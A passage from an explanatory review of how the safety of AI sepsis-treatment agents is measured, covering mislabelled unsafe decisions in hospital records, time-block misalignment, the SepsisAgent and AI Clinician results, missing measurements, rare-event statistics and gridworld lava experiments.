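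Without advice, physicians did so in 47.1% of decisions. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so in 56.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in only 31.8%. The physicians therefore often corrected poor advice, many by choosing a treatment next to the recommended one, for example by accepting the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor.

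But doctors also followed the advice too readily. They chose the exact treatment the model recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen the advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. The study doesn't show how often this would injure a patient, because a treatment without the top rating can still be safe. It does suggest that doctors are much worse at spotting a plausible error than the 83% from the simulation implies.

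Another group of physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid, the closest the experiment came to labelling unsafe decisions. They chose a top-rated treatment in 42.9% of decisions, slightly less often than unaided physicians, but this difference was not significant either. When the list was poor, they chose the treatments on it only 4.1% of the time, against 15.5% for physicians without advice. Some of those treatments were good ones that the model had wrongly marked as dangerous, and the physicians mostly avoided these too.

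## Faults in hospital records that distort the labels

In the AI Clinician study, a computer compared the recorded numbers at 984,269 decision points with the four definitions and marked every match as unsafe, without anyone judging the decisions individually. Faults in the records can therefore make the labels wrong. The records can put a measurement and a treatment in the wrong order, and they often leave out the doctor's reason. An agent trained on wrong labels may learn to avoid a good decision, and counting labelled errors would make that look like an improvement.

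### The order of events inside a four-hour block

Hospital staff record measurements and treatments at irregular times. Most sepsis studies cut these records into four-hour blocks, a convention that the AI Clinician made popular. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes how developers add up the fluid in each block, take the highest vasopressor dose and summarise the measurements, often as averages. The block no longer shows the order of events within it.

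Developers must then decide which treatment belongs with which state. Take the rule about untreated low blood pressure. Let $m_k$ be the average MAP in block $k$, $v_k$ the highest vasopressor dose and $f_k$ the fluid in mL an hour. The label is

$$c_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_k < 55,\; v_j = 0 \text{ and } f_j \le 20\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $j$ is either $k$, the same block, or $k+1$, the next one.

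If developers use the same block, the state can include measurements taken after the treatment began, which the doctor could not have known when deciding. Sun and Tang instead use the next block, a pairing they take from *Off by a Beat* (2025). That workshop paper, by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, is about temporal misalignment, a mismatch in time between the measurements and the treatment paired with them.

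Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low in hour one, and a doctor starts a vasopressor at the beginning of hour three. The hourly mean arterial pressure (MAP) readings for the first four hours are 50, 48, 55 and 63, which average 54. The patient recovers quickly, so the doctor stops the drug at the end of hour four and gives almost no fluid in the next four hours.

| Treatment paired with the low pressure | MAP in the state | Vasopressor | Label |
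|---|---|---|---|
| Same block (hours 1–4) | 54 | Yes | Not unsafe |
| Next block (hours 5–8) | 54 | No | Unsafe |

The doctor acted identically in both rows. Under the second pairing, training would penalise a failure to treat that never happened. That pairing would also match the vasopressor with the block before hour one, when blood pressure was still normal, so the drug would appear unnecessary and the pressure would appear to fall after it was given.

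The first pairing isn't always better for an agent that has to act on what is already known, because the state in that pairing includes the readings of 55 and 63, which came after the drug. Averaging can also hide the problem completely. If the last two readings had been 66 and 72, the average would have been 59, and neither pairing would have produced a label despite two hours at about 50.

Blocks can also record hazards that didn't occur. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 60 in hour one, on a vasopressor dose of 0.7 µg/kg/min. The pressure then jumps to 110 for three hours, and the doctor immediately cuts the dose to 0.2. The block's average pressure is 97.5 and its highest dose is 0.7, so it meets the definition of a maximum dose given to a patient with high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that such decisions by doctors were more common in sicker patients, and suggested that staff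 had left some of them on high doses by mistake. The timing of changes within a block could produce the same pattern, since sicker patients are more likely to have needed a high dose earlier in the block.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang list the time-step lengths of 13 earlier studies, including four hours for the AI Clinician, but not how each study paired states with treatments, so the list is not evidence that the data for the original or the retrained agent were misaligned. Festor and colleagues' 2022 study may have used shorter steps. Gottesman and colleagues' MIMIC-III data covered 19,275 patients, which at 13 four-hour steps each would give about 250,000 decision points. Festor and colleagues had almost four times as many, which hourly steps would explain.

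### How often the order goes wrong

Shorter blocks help less than one might expect when doctors respond quickly. If a doctor responds to a measurement after a delay $d$, and the measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere in a block of length $L$, the chance that both land in the same block is

$$P(\text{same block}) = 1 - \frac{d}{L} \qquad (d < L).$$

With four-hour blocks, a treatment given two hours after its cause has a 50% chance of falling in the same block as that cause. For a treatment given after 14 minutes, the chance is 94%, or 77% with hourly blocks. Under next-block pairing, treatments in the same block as their cause appear to come before it, so the fault affects prompt care most.

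Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often grouping records into time blocks reverses the apparent order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin, staff raised the insulin rate after a high reading in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and reduced or stopped insulin after a low reading in 2,049. The order was reversed in more than 70% of these pairs, and the proportion grew with the length of the block. The records came from MIMIC-IV, but insulin is not a sepsis treatment, and the proportion for vasopressors could be higher or lower.

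Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients to test whether such errors harm an agent. They trained a program to stand in for a competent clinician and recorded its decisions, which came at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They then trained agents with three offline algorithms, on the original records and on versions cut into blocks, and tested the agents on virtual patients not used in training.

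With four-hour blocks, every agent performed worse than the stand-in clinician it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original records. Frost and colleagues had used next-block pairing, a correction that did not solve the problem on its own. Fitted Q evaluation on the same blocks did not detect the poor performance, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times higher than the agents achieved.

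The reward in this simulator also included a penalty of 10,000 points for letting glucose reach a life-threatening extreme, but the two algorithms that learn from reward still tended to produce the most such extremes when trained on blocks. The penalty applied to an outcome rather than a labelled decision, but the result suggests that a large penalty cannot make up for distorted records. It is uncertain how far this applies to sepsis, because the simulator's decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the agents had only a few measurements to use.

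Researchers could shorten the blocks to time the labels better, but this may make estimates of whether the agent helps patients less reliable. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. Agents with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall in one of two training set-ups. But with shorter steps, the agent makes more decisions per patient and has more chances to choose differently from the doctors. During model selection, the effective number of patients behind an importance-sampling estimate reached more than 350 with eight-hour data and at most about 80 with one-hour data.

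### Dangerous decisions that doctors made on purpose

Records with perfect timing would still omit the doctor's reasons. A dying patient may have chosen comfort over further treatment, so staff leave falling blood pressure untreated. The recorded measurements and doses would look the same if staff had neglected the patient. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, and warn that those they missed inflated the count of unsafe decisions and distorted what the agent learned.

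Suppose 100 decisions to leave low blood pressure untreated are all labelled unsafe. Sixty of the patients were well enough to do without treatment, 30 were neglected, and 10 were dying and had refused further treatment. An agent that treated only the 10 dying patients would make 10% fewer labelled errors, and so would an agent that treated only 10 of the neglected patients. Both agents would get the same safety score, even though the first would have helped nobody and overridden the wishes of 10 people. Retraining the AI Clinician removed 1,150 labelled errors, but the published counts do not show how many of those were real errors.

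The effect on learning is harder to predict, because leaving low blood pressure untreated looks good among the patients who were fairly well and deadly among those who were dying. An agent that learns from survival mixes the two groups unless its state separates them. A penalty for leaving low pressure untreated then pushes it towards treating both, although neither needed treatment.

The problem is more dangerous for patients with a brain haemorrhage, because doctors sometimes raise their blood pressure on purpose. The highest vasopressor dose is labelled unsafe when mean arterial pressure (MAP) is above 95, but for these patients that dose can be the treatment, and withholding it could cause brain damage. If the agent's state doesn't show the haemorrhage, the agent will learn from the penalty to withhold the drug from them too, which creates a new hazard that the labels don't cover.

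Such haemorrhage patients are probably rare, but a few dozen could account for a noticeable share of the labels. Doctors made the labelled decision, giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, only 2,986 times, and one patient can contribute many decision points.

Developers could add diagnoses and orders limiting treatment to the agent's state, where the hospital records them. An easier first step would be for clinicians to read the notes for a random sample of, say, 200 decisions labelled unsafe and estimate how many were real errors. If only half were, a 6% fall in labelled errors would be much weaker evidence of safer decisions than it seems.

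### An agent that may have copied the withdrawal of treatment

An agent that learns mainly by imitating doctors treats a deliberate withdrawal of treatment as an example to follow, even if the withdrawal made sense only because the patient was dying. Ren and Liao call it toxic mimicry when an agent learns a harmful pattern from the records as if it were good treatment. They cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that involved withdrawing life support ranged from 0% to 84%. With that much variation, an agent could learn a practice from one hospital that would be very inappropriate in another.

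One study compared two agents trained on MIMIC-III. The first, MedDT, receives the patient's measurements and earlier doses and learns to reproduce the doctor's next dose. The second, HCT-RL, does not receive the earlier doses, so it cannot simply continue them. It also learns from reward, gives less weight to the doctors' most common choices, and lowers its estimates for treatments missing from the records.

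MedDT looked better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its average squared error in reproducing the doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742, and its fitted Q evaluation score was slightly higher, at 65.3 compared with 63.4.

Ren and Liao then tested both agents on altered measurements, a method they call a counterfactual clinical audit. In the main test, they set all of a patient's lactate values to one fixed value and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for 15 values, from very low to extremely high, and averaged each agent's doses over all test patients at each value.

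MedDT's treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the extremes. HCT-RL's treatment rose at every step, but only by about 10% over the whole range. Ren and Liao describe MedDT's result as a falling vasopressor dose, but the test combined fluid and vasopressor into a single number, so it can't show which of the two fell.

Under the guidelines, clinicians use lactate to guide resuscitation and adjust vasopressors to reach a target blood pressure. The test held blood pressure constant, so it is debatable whether a higher lactate alone called for more vasopressor, and therefore whether the agent's response was wrong. Extremely high lactate with otherwise unchanged measurements may also be so rare that the agent had almost no examples to learn from.

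Ren and Liao's second test is more convincing because it covered only vasopressors and lowered the blood pressure. They lowered it once with everything else unchanged, and once with heart rate and lactate also rising, as happens when a patient is collapsing. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply for the collapsing patients, while MedDT's doses hardly differed between the two situations. On MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital, MedDT gave the collapsing patients less vasopressor than those with low blood pressure alone. Ren and Liao did not repeat the lactate test on MIMIC-IV.

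The third test added random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Ren and Liao treat creatinine as irrelevant to these doses, which is questionable because a patient with failing kidneys may tolerate less fluid. Across five training runs, MedDT's doses changed about twice as much as HCT-RL's. The gap was wider on MIMIC-IV because HCT-RL's average sensitivity to the noise fell from 0.032 to 0.003. MedDT's barely changed, from 0.060 to 0.062, although Ren and Liao conclude that its weakness grew.

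The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust MedDT, but weaker evidence of why it failed. The records had no labels for comfort care, and Ren and Liao did not retrain MedDT with dying patients' records removed to see whether the fault disappeared. HCT-RL differs from MedDT in its inputs, its training goal and its use of reward, so the comparison does not establish which change helped. The lactate and blood-pressure results also come from a single training run of each agent.

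Audits like this compare the agent with a guideline instead of with labels computed from records, so a doctor's unexplained decision cannot make a bad response count as correct. But they find only the hazards that somebody thinks to test for. An agent that gave too much fluid to patients with heart failure could pass all three tests. Ren and Liao regard a pass as a minimum requirement before trials with patients.

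## Sepsis agents tested on new patients, in emergency departments and in other hospitals

Festor and colleagues counted the AI Clinician's dangerous decisions in the same records it was trained on. Other researchers have since tested sepsis agents on patients whose records were not used in training, some of them at a second hospital. They reported unsafe decisions for new patients in Boston, but only outcomes for patients in Amsterdam, who were further removed from the training data.

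### SepsisAgent on new patients from Boston

SepsisAgent is a language model that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Wu, Yan and colleagues (*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, 2026) built it from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. They used 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, set aside a tenth for testing, and randomly drew 725 of the test stays to compare SepsisAgent with other agents.

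Before each decision, SepsisAgent proposes up to three pairs of doses. A second program, the Clinical World Model, predicts the patient's measurements four hours after each pair. SepsisAgent can then request more predictions or prescribe.

Training had three stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 received about 100,000 patient descriptions, each with treatment guidelines and the doctor's recorded decision, and wrote reasoning that led to that decision. It was instructed not to mention that it had seen the answer. SepsisAgent learned to reproduce the reasoning and the dose. The second stage added about 1,000 examples of consulting the simulator, and these also ended in the doctor's choice.

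The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 3,000 simulated courses of treatment. The agent gained 15 points if the simulated patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller rewards for changes in lactate and organ function. It lost 10 points for violating the guidelines. Under this scoring, a violation raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points, compared with 15 percentage points for the retrained AI Clinician.

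The penalty is weaker than this for the sickest patients. Wu and colleagues multiplied each total by 0.1 and raised any score below −2 to −2. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a patient who dies after a violation would score −2.5 without this limit, so the limit removes half of the penalty for the violation. For a patient with a 10% chance of survival, a violation increases the expected score if it raises that chance by more than 22 percentage points.

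The researchers counted two kinds of unsafe action, adapted from the AI Clinician's scenarios A and B. Extreme underdosing means no vasopressor and at most a low dose of fluid when mean arterial pressure (MAP) is below 55. Extreme overdosing means the highest vasopressor level when MAP is above 95. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the 725 patients had the average of 11.6 decisions each, or about 8,400 in total.

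| | Underdosing | Overdosing | Both | Unsafe decisions in 8,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.35% | 0.19% | 0.54% | 45 |
| AI Clinician | 0.53% | 2.34% | 2.87% | 241 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training | 0.62% | 2.13% | 2.75% | 231 |
| o3 with simulator and guidelines | 0.09% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 28 |
| SepsisAgent | 0.08% | 0.14% | 0.22% | 18 |

SepsisAgent made 18 of these errors and the doctors made 45. That difference is probably more than chance, unless a few patients account for most of the errors. SepsisAgent overdosed in about 12 decisions and the doctors in about 16, a difference that could easily be chance.

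Most of the improvement came from imitating doctors, who rarely make unsafe decisions. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75% to 1.09% after the first stage and to 0.51% after the second, close to the doctors' rate of 0.54%. Reinforcement learning, the only stage with a penalty, then reduced it to 0.22%.

The result for the AI Clinician is more worrying. In the 2022 study, the original agent overdosed patients with high blood pressure less often than doctors did. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, an agent of that name did so about 12 times as often as doctors. The two studies used different databases and probably different versions of the agent, and the earlier counts came from training data, any of which could explain the difference. But an agent that is safer than doctors on one dataset is not necessarily safer on another, even within one hospital.

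Doctors also underdosed less often in Wu and colleagues' study, in 0.35% of all decisions compared with 1.6% in the 2022 study. Medical practice may have improved, but Wu and colleagues also averaged blood pressure over four hours, which hides short periods of very low pressure.

### Rules that training had largely covered

Wu and colleagues used the two unsafe-action rules only for evaluation, but the guidelines they used in training overlap with much of what those rules cover.

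One training guideline required a vasopressor whenever MAP stayed below 65 despite fluid. Underdosing a patient whose MAP was below 55 after enough fluid would therefore have broken that guideline as well as the test's underdosing rule. The test's rule is stricter only for patients who have not yet had enough fluid. The training guidelines could allow a low dose of fluid alone for these patients, but the test counts that as unsafe if MAP is below 55. On overdosing, the training guidelines preferred a MAP target of 65 to higher targets, which is also a reason not to give the highest dose at a MAP of 95.

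The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can apply learned rules to new patients from the same hospital. It provides little evidence of how the agent would handle hazards that nobody listed, because the test contains hardly any.

Much of the benefit was also available without training. With the simulator but no guidelines, o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, took unsafe actions in 2.36% of decisions. Adding a short version of the guidelines to its instructions cut this to 0.33%. The same addition cut the rate from 3.46% to 2.18% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 4.50% to 1.94% for Gemini 3 Flash, leaving both far above o3. If a hazard can be described in a sentence, including that sentence in a capable model's instructions may work nearly as well as the training programme.

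Access to the simulator alone did not make these general models safer overall. All three overdosed patients slightly more often with it. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to a greedy strategy, in which a model prescribes for an immediate rise in blood pressure without accounting for the drugs' later harms. Four people with emergency-medicine training checked the failures in a sample of 241 patients. They confirmed overdosing in 7.1% to 10.3% of patients for the general models and in two patients for SepsisAgent. They checked only failures that the rules had defined and did not read every prescription for new kinds of mistake.

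### A fluid dose that neither rule can catch

One published example shows what such a reader might find. The patient is a 76-year-old man at the start of his stay in intensive care. His MAP is 69.8, his lactate is slightly raised at 2.6, and he is producing plenty of urine. His blood oxygen saturation is only 91%, even though he is breathing pure oxygen. His arterial oxygen pressure is 107 mm Hg, whereas healthy lungs would give well over 400 on pure oxygen.

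SepsisAgent asked the simulator about three doses of fluid, all without a vasopressor.

| Predicted after four hours | Low fluid | Medium fluid | Very high fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mm Hg) | 70.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 99.5% | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| Urine (mL) | 56 | 1,719 | 679 |
| Platelets (thousand per µL) | 59 | 220 | 181 |

It prescribed the very high dose, citing improvements in lactate and blood pressure and good urine output. Oxygen does not appear in the published reasoning for this decision, although the simulator had predicted a saturation nine points lower than with the low dose.

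Extra fluid can worsen severe lung failure, but neither Festor and colleagues' four scenarios nor Wu and colleagues' two rules cover this hazard. Because this patient's MAP is between 55 and 95, no dose could be labelled unsafe.

The prescription may still be defensible. Guidelines recommend at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours for sepsis patients whose tissues get too little blood, and a raised lactate is a sign of that. The reading of pure oxygen may also reflect only the first minutes after arrival. A doctor would need the full record to judge the prescription, and one example cannot give an error rate. But the example shows how an agent could score perfectly on both rules and still ignore the most alarming number on the chart.

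The simulator's predictions in this example are hard to believe. A low dose of fluid would not normally cut a patient's platelets from 151 to 59 in four hours, and it is odd that a medium dose produces more than twice as much urine as a very high one. Later in the example, the simulator predicts a negative level for a liver enzyme, which is impossible.

Wu and colleagues report that the simulator predicts well in general, scoring 0.94 for whether a patient will need a ventilator and 0.80 for death within 90 days, where 0.5 is guessing. These scores compare its predictions with what happened after the treatments doctors chose. SepsisAgent needs predictions that change correctly when the dose changes, and the scores do not measure this.

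Hospital records may contain little of that information. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) compares predictions of changes in sepsis severity made with and without knowledge of the treatment. In preliminary results, adding the treatment did not significantly improve the predictions. The researchers suspect that doctors' actions in the training data vary too little. A simulator trained on such records could forecast patients' conditions accurately by identifying who is very ill, but still predict the effects of an unusual dose very poorly. An agent trained in that simulator would then learn little about hazards that its written guidelines don't cover.

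### A constraint and then a filter

More traditional agents can't read a guideline as a language model can, so they have to learn it from numbers, and they seem to learn it badly. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) trained an agent under four constraints drawn from international sepsis guidelines and tested it on ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into a fixed table of patient states and the probabilities of moving between them.

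The constrained agent broke at least one guideline in 22.88% of cases. This was the lowest rate of any agent they compared. They then added a filter, and violations fell to 0.41%. (The abstract gives the reduction as 97.2%, but its own figures give 98.2%.)

The filter changed about 21% of the agent's choices, so the agent and filter together amount to a different policy from the one the researchers trained. The reported survival of 78.4% among simulated patients is for the agent without the filter. Survival with the filter could be higher or lower.

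The violation rate is not comparable to SepsisAgent's 0.22%, because the four constraints are evidently much broader than the two rules about extreme doses used for SepsisAgent. Generalising to new patients is also easy on this benchmark, because they come from the same probability table as the old ones and cannot introduce diseases, monitors or care practices that the table lacks.

### Missing measurements in the emergency department

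An emergency department treats many of the same patients as intensive care, but a few hours earlier and with fewer measurements. For example, measuring central venous pressure (CVP) requires a catheter in a large vein near the heart, which most emergency patients do not have. Two of the AI Clinician's four safety scenarios depend on CVP. SepsisAgent's 42 measurements do not include CVP even in intensive care, and its safety test contains neither of those scenarios.

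Scenario C labels giving no fluid as dangerous when mean arterial pressure (MAP) is at most 55 and central venous pressure (CVP) is at most 5. If nobody has measured the CVP, all the ways a computer can treat the rule are bad.

It can treat the rule as not met. The rule then never fires, and the hospital's safety record improves for the wrong reason. If a share $h$ of decisions is truly dangerous, and the key measurement is missing in a share $m$ of those, the counted rate is

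$$h_{\text{counted}} = h\,(1-m).$$

Suppose an agent makes 20 dangerous decisions in every 1,000. In an emergency department where the measurement is missing for 70% of those 20, researchers would count only 6, so the rate would appear to be less than a third of what it is.

Filling in the missing value has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues carry the last measurement forward, and if there is none, they use the median of the training patients. A median is an ordinary value, so it will almost never trigger a rule about extreme values. Carrying a value forward fails when a patient deteriorates between measurements. If blood pressure was 70 on arrival and has since fallen to 50, both the agent and the safety rule will keep using 70 until someone takes another reading.

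A filter that cautiously treats every unknown central venous pressure as low would require fluid for every emergency patient with very low blood pressure. That would include patients whose hearts are failing, who may need the opposite and could be harmed by the fluid.

The rule would be better with a third result, "unknown", which would trigger a request for the measurement or pass the decision to a doctor. Some agents similarly abstain when a patient is unfamiliar. Researchers should also report how often the result was unknown, because a low error rate means little if the rule could not be applied to most patients.

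Treatment given before the records began can also be missing. SepsisAgent's timeline begins on admission to intensive care, and its training guidelines require fluid in the first three hours after that if the patient shows signs of poor circulation. By then, many patients will have spent hours in an emergency department and received litres of fluid. None of the 42 measurements records this. A patient who has just had three litres could therefore look the same as one who has had none, and the guidelines would call for fluid in both cases. If developers moved such an agent into the emergency department, its timeline would start closer to when treatment began, but it would have even fewer laboratory results.

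### From one hospital to another

Wu and colleagues also tested SepsisAgent on 2,862 patients from a second dataset, MIMIC-III. Its estimated value was higher than the doctors' by all three methods of off-policy evaluation, and higher than the other agents' by two. MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, although the researchers call these patients "out-of-distribution". The periods the two databases cover overlap by about four years, so some patients could be in both unless the researchers removed them. The test is useful because it covers older records in a different format, but it is not external validation. The researchers reported only estimated values for these patients. They did not report unsafe actions, although they could have checked for them with the same two rules.

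Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a second hospital in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. To get a better reward than survival alone, they had a language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and score each hospital stay from 1, for a sudden death that doctors might have prevented, to 5, for a good recovery. On a sample of 150 summaries, the model's scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The researchers then used pairs of stays with different scores to train a neural network that gives a reward to each patient state and treatment.

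This reward includes some information that the measurements leave out. For example, the scoring instructions mention comfort care and hospice, so the score can reflect a decision to stop treatment. But each score covers a whole hospital stay, so it cannot show whether a single dose was withheld through neglect or because a dying patient did not want it.

For the second hospital, Tan and colleagues used the records of 4,404 sepsis patients in Amsterdam. Four of the original measurements, including two tests of blood clotting, were unavailable there, so the researchers trained a new reward on the Boston data without them. They applied this reward unchanged in Amsterdam, where it still tracked outcomes such as survival and days without organ support. Then they trained new treatment policies on the Amsterdam data.

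The study therefore reused the Boston reward in Amsterdam, but not the Boston policy. It offers some evidence that a definition of good care learned in Boston also makes sense in Amsterdam. It cannot show whether an agent trained in Boston would make dangerous decisions in Amsterdam, because it did not test such an agent on Amsterdam patients, even retrospectively.

The method of judging the policies also has problems. Tan and colleagues measured how far the doctors' doses were from the policy's doses for each patient, and found that greater disagreement went with more deaths and slower recovery. The pattern held in both cities but was weaker in Amsterdam. This method resembles the shortcut that Gottesman and colleagues criticised, but improves on it by adjusting for how ill patients were at the start and by including a comparison with a policy that chose at random, which showed no such consistent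 pattern.

A policy of never treating anyone would have been a harder comparison. The gap between its doses and the doctors' doses equals whatever the doctors gave, and doctors give larger doses to patients who are getting worse. Disagreement with this useless policy would therefore be associated with more deaths, even after adjusting for how ill patients were at the start. Tan and colleagues' policy favoured minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so some of its apparent benefit could come from the same effect. The finding that disagreement was associated with heavier use of drugs and fluid is especially weak evidence, because disagreeing with a policy that recommends low doses almost always means giving more.

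OVISS, a 2025 study, used reinforcement learning on records from several databases to look for the best time to add vasopressin, a second drug that doctors give when noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) alone does not raise the blood pressure enough. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, the learned strategy started vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of about 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 in practice.

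OVISS judged its rule by patients' outcomes, without using a list of dangerous decisions. It reported a surprisingly large effect on deaths. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, contrasts this effect with the pooled result of randomised trials, in which the risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them. The uncertainty runs from 0.87 to 1.04, so the drugs may have no benefit. The guide advises caution but doesn't dismiss the OVISS result, because the benefit could depend on choosing the right patients and the right time. If so, a rule could lower average deaths across many hospitals while harming one group of patients by giving them the drug too early, and the average would hide that harm.

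A randomised trial called VASSPR should provide better evidence on timing. Its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes hospitals alternating between starting vasopressin at a total vasopressor dose of 0.1 and at 0.4. Doctors can depart from the assigned threshold for individual patients. The trial tests fixed thresholds instead of the OVISS rule, but it will compare observed outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues regard most recommendations from treatment agents as hypotheses to test.

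Researchers could count an agent's listed errors in a second hospital without estimating survival or running a trial. They could freeze an agent trained in Boston, give it the recorded states of Amsterdam patients, and count how often it recommends no treatment at a MAP below 55. The count would still cover only the states that patients reached under the Amsterdam doctors' treatment. Strangely, researchers who already have both databases rarely report it.

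### Why a sepsis alarm is easier to move

Models that only predict sepsis have had much larger tests. Sepsis Watch, a Duke Health model, warns of sepsis in emergency patients. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. It scored between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

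This result is impressive but apparently unusual. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, says such success across health systems is uncommon among sepsis models. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in a test on 227,091 hospital stays. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports large differences between institutions and many false alarms, and recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

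A treatment agent is harder to test than either. Valan and colleagues could check every prediction because the record shows whether each patient developed sepsis, regardless of what the model predicted. The record does not show how a patient would have responded to a dose they did not receive, so an agent's recommendation of that dose cannot be checked in the same way.

The usual score for predictions depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same despite errors that would be dangerous in treatment. If every monitor in a new hospital read 5 mm Hg too high, a model that ranked patients by blood pressure alone would produce the same order and get the same score. But a patient with a true mean arterial pressure of 52 would appear to have 57, so a rule about pressures below 55 would no longer apply.

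A model with a high score can still raise many false alarms. At Summa Health, Sepsis Watch scored only 0.177 to 0.252 on another measure, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different alarm settings. Low values are normal when a disease is rare, and a doctor can check a false alarm before acting, but an agent that recommended a powerful drug after each one would do more harm.

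### How many dangerous moments a test contains

The most serious listed hazards may be so rare that an ordinary test includes few cases of them. In the AI Clinician's records, the condition for scenario C, low pressure in both the arteries and the veins, occurred at 661 of 984,269 decision points, or about 7 in 10,000.

Suppose an agent makes no mistake in $n$ such situations. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time is

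$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 7$ this is 35%. Even an agent that fails in one in three cases would have about a 6% chance of passing a test with 10,000 decisions.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Cases needed without a failure | Decision points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% or more | 7 | about 10,000 |
| 5% or more | 59 | about 88,000 |
| 1% or more | 299 | about 445,000 |

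If such situations were as common in SepsisAgent's test as in the AI Clinician's records, the test's roughly 8,400 decisions would include five or six of them. Even if there were six and the agent handled them all correctly, its true failure rate in such situations could still be 39%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not. A patient whose blood pressure is very low at one decision point often has low blood pressure at the next, and the agent will probably make the same choice. If each patient contributes three or four such points, the seven cases come from two patients. In the worst case, where all decisions for a patient succeed or fail together, the upper limit rises to 78%.

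Dividing errors by all decisions makes this problem easy to miss. An agent that failed in every scenario C situation would add only 0.07 percentage points to its total unsafe rate, about as much as all of SepsisAgent's underdosing. Researchers should therefore divide each type of error by the number of situations in which it was possible. For SepsisAgent's underdosing, those are the decisions at which MAP was below 55.

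Data on separate patient groups are also scarce. Wu and colleagues report unsafe rates only for all test patients combined, not by age, sex, ethnicity or existing disease. Tan and colleagues show how doses differ between patients with less and more organ failure, but doses alone are not enough to identify which decisions were dangerous. SepsisAgent made only about 18 errors, too few to compare once divided among several groups. If a disease affects 5% of patients, and scenario C is as common among them as among everyone else, researchers would find one case of scenario C in a patient with that disease in about 30,000 decision points.

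Researchers don't have to sample at random, however. They could search a large database for patients in any of the dangerous situations on the list and reserve them all for testing. With 661 independent cases and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall below 0.5%. But the agent would then have no examples of these situations to learn from, so researchers would have to decide how many cases to use for training and how many for testing.

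## Game experiments that vary how many dangerous situations an agent trains on

Hospital records contain a fixed number of dangerous moments, so researchers can't easily use them to test how an agent's safety depends on how many it has trained on. They can test this in a computer game, where they know every danger, can generate as many levels as they like, and can count fatal mistakes directly instead of estimating outcomes from other people's decisions. The main experiments date from 2017 and 2019 and used small neural networks, so their exact failure rates are a poor guide to current agents.

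### Lava in a five-by-five grid

In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) built a game on a 25-cell grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent gains a point for reaching the goal and loses a point for stepping on the lava, which counts as a catastrophe. If it does neither within 50 steps, the game ends without points, which the researchers regard as an acceptable failure. Levels differ only in their layout.

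Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of every action. The agents trained on between 1 and 1,000 layouts and were then tested on new ones without further learning. The new layouts came from the same source and contained the same danger, so they correspond to held-out patients.

After training on 1,000 layouts, the agent played those layouts almost perfectly but still walked into lava on some new ones, even though the lava was a single red cell that it had met many times before. The graphs plot catastrophes in new layouts on a scale from 0 to 9%, so most games ended without one. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 layouts, although that work did not measure safety.

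In a harder version, the agent saw only the three-by-three patch around it and uncovered the rest of the map by moving. It solved fewer new layouts, but its catastrophe rate was similar. This is not very surprising, because the patch shows any adjacent lava before the agent steps into it.

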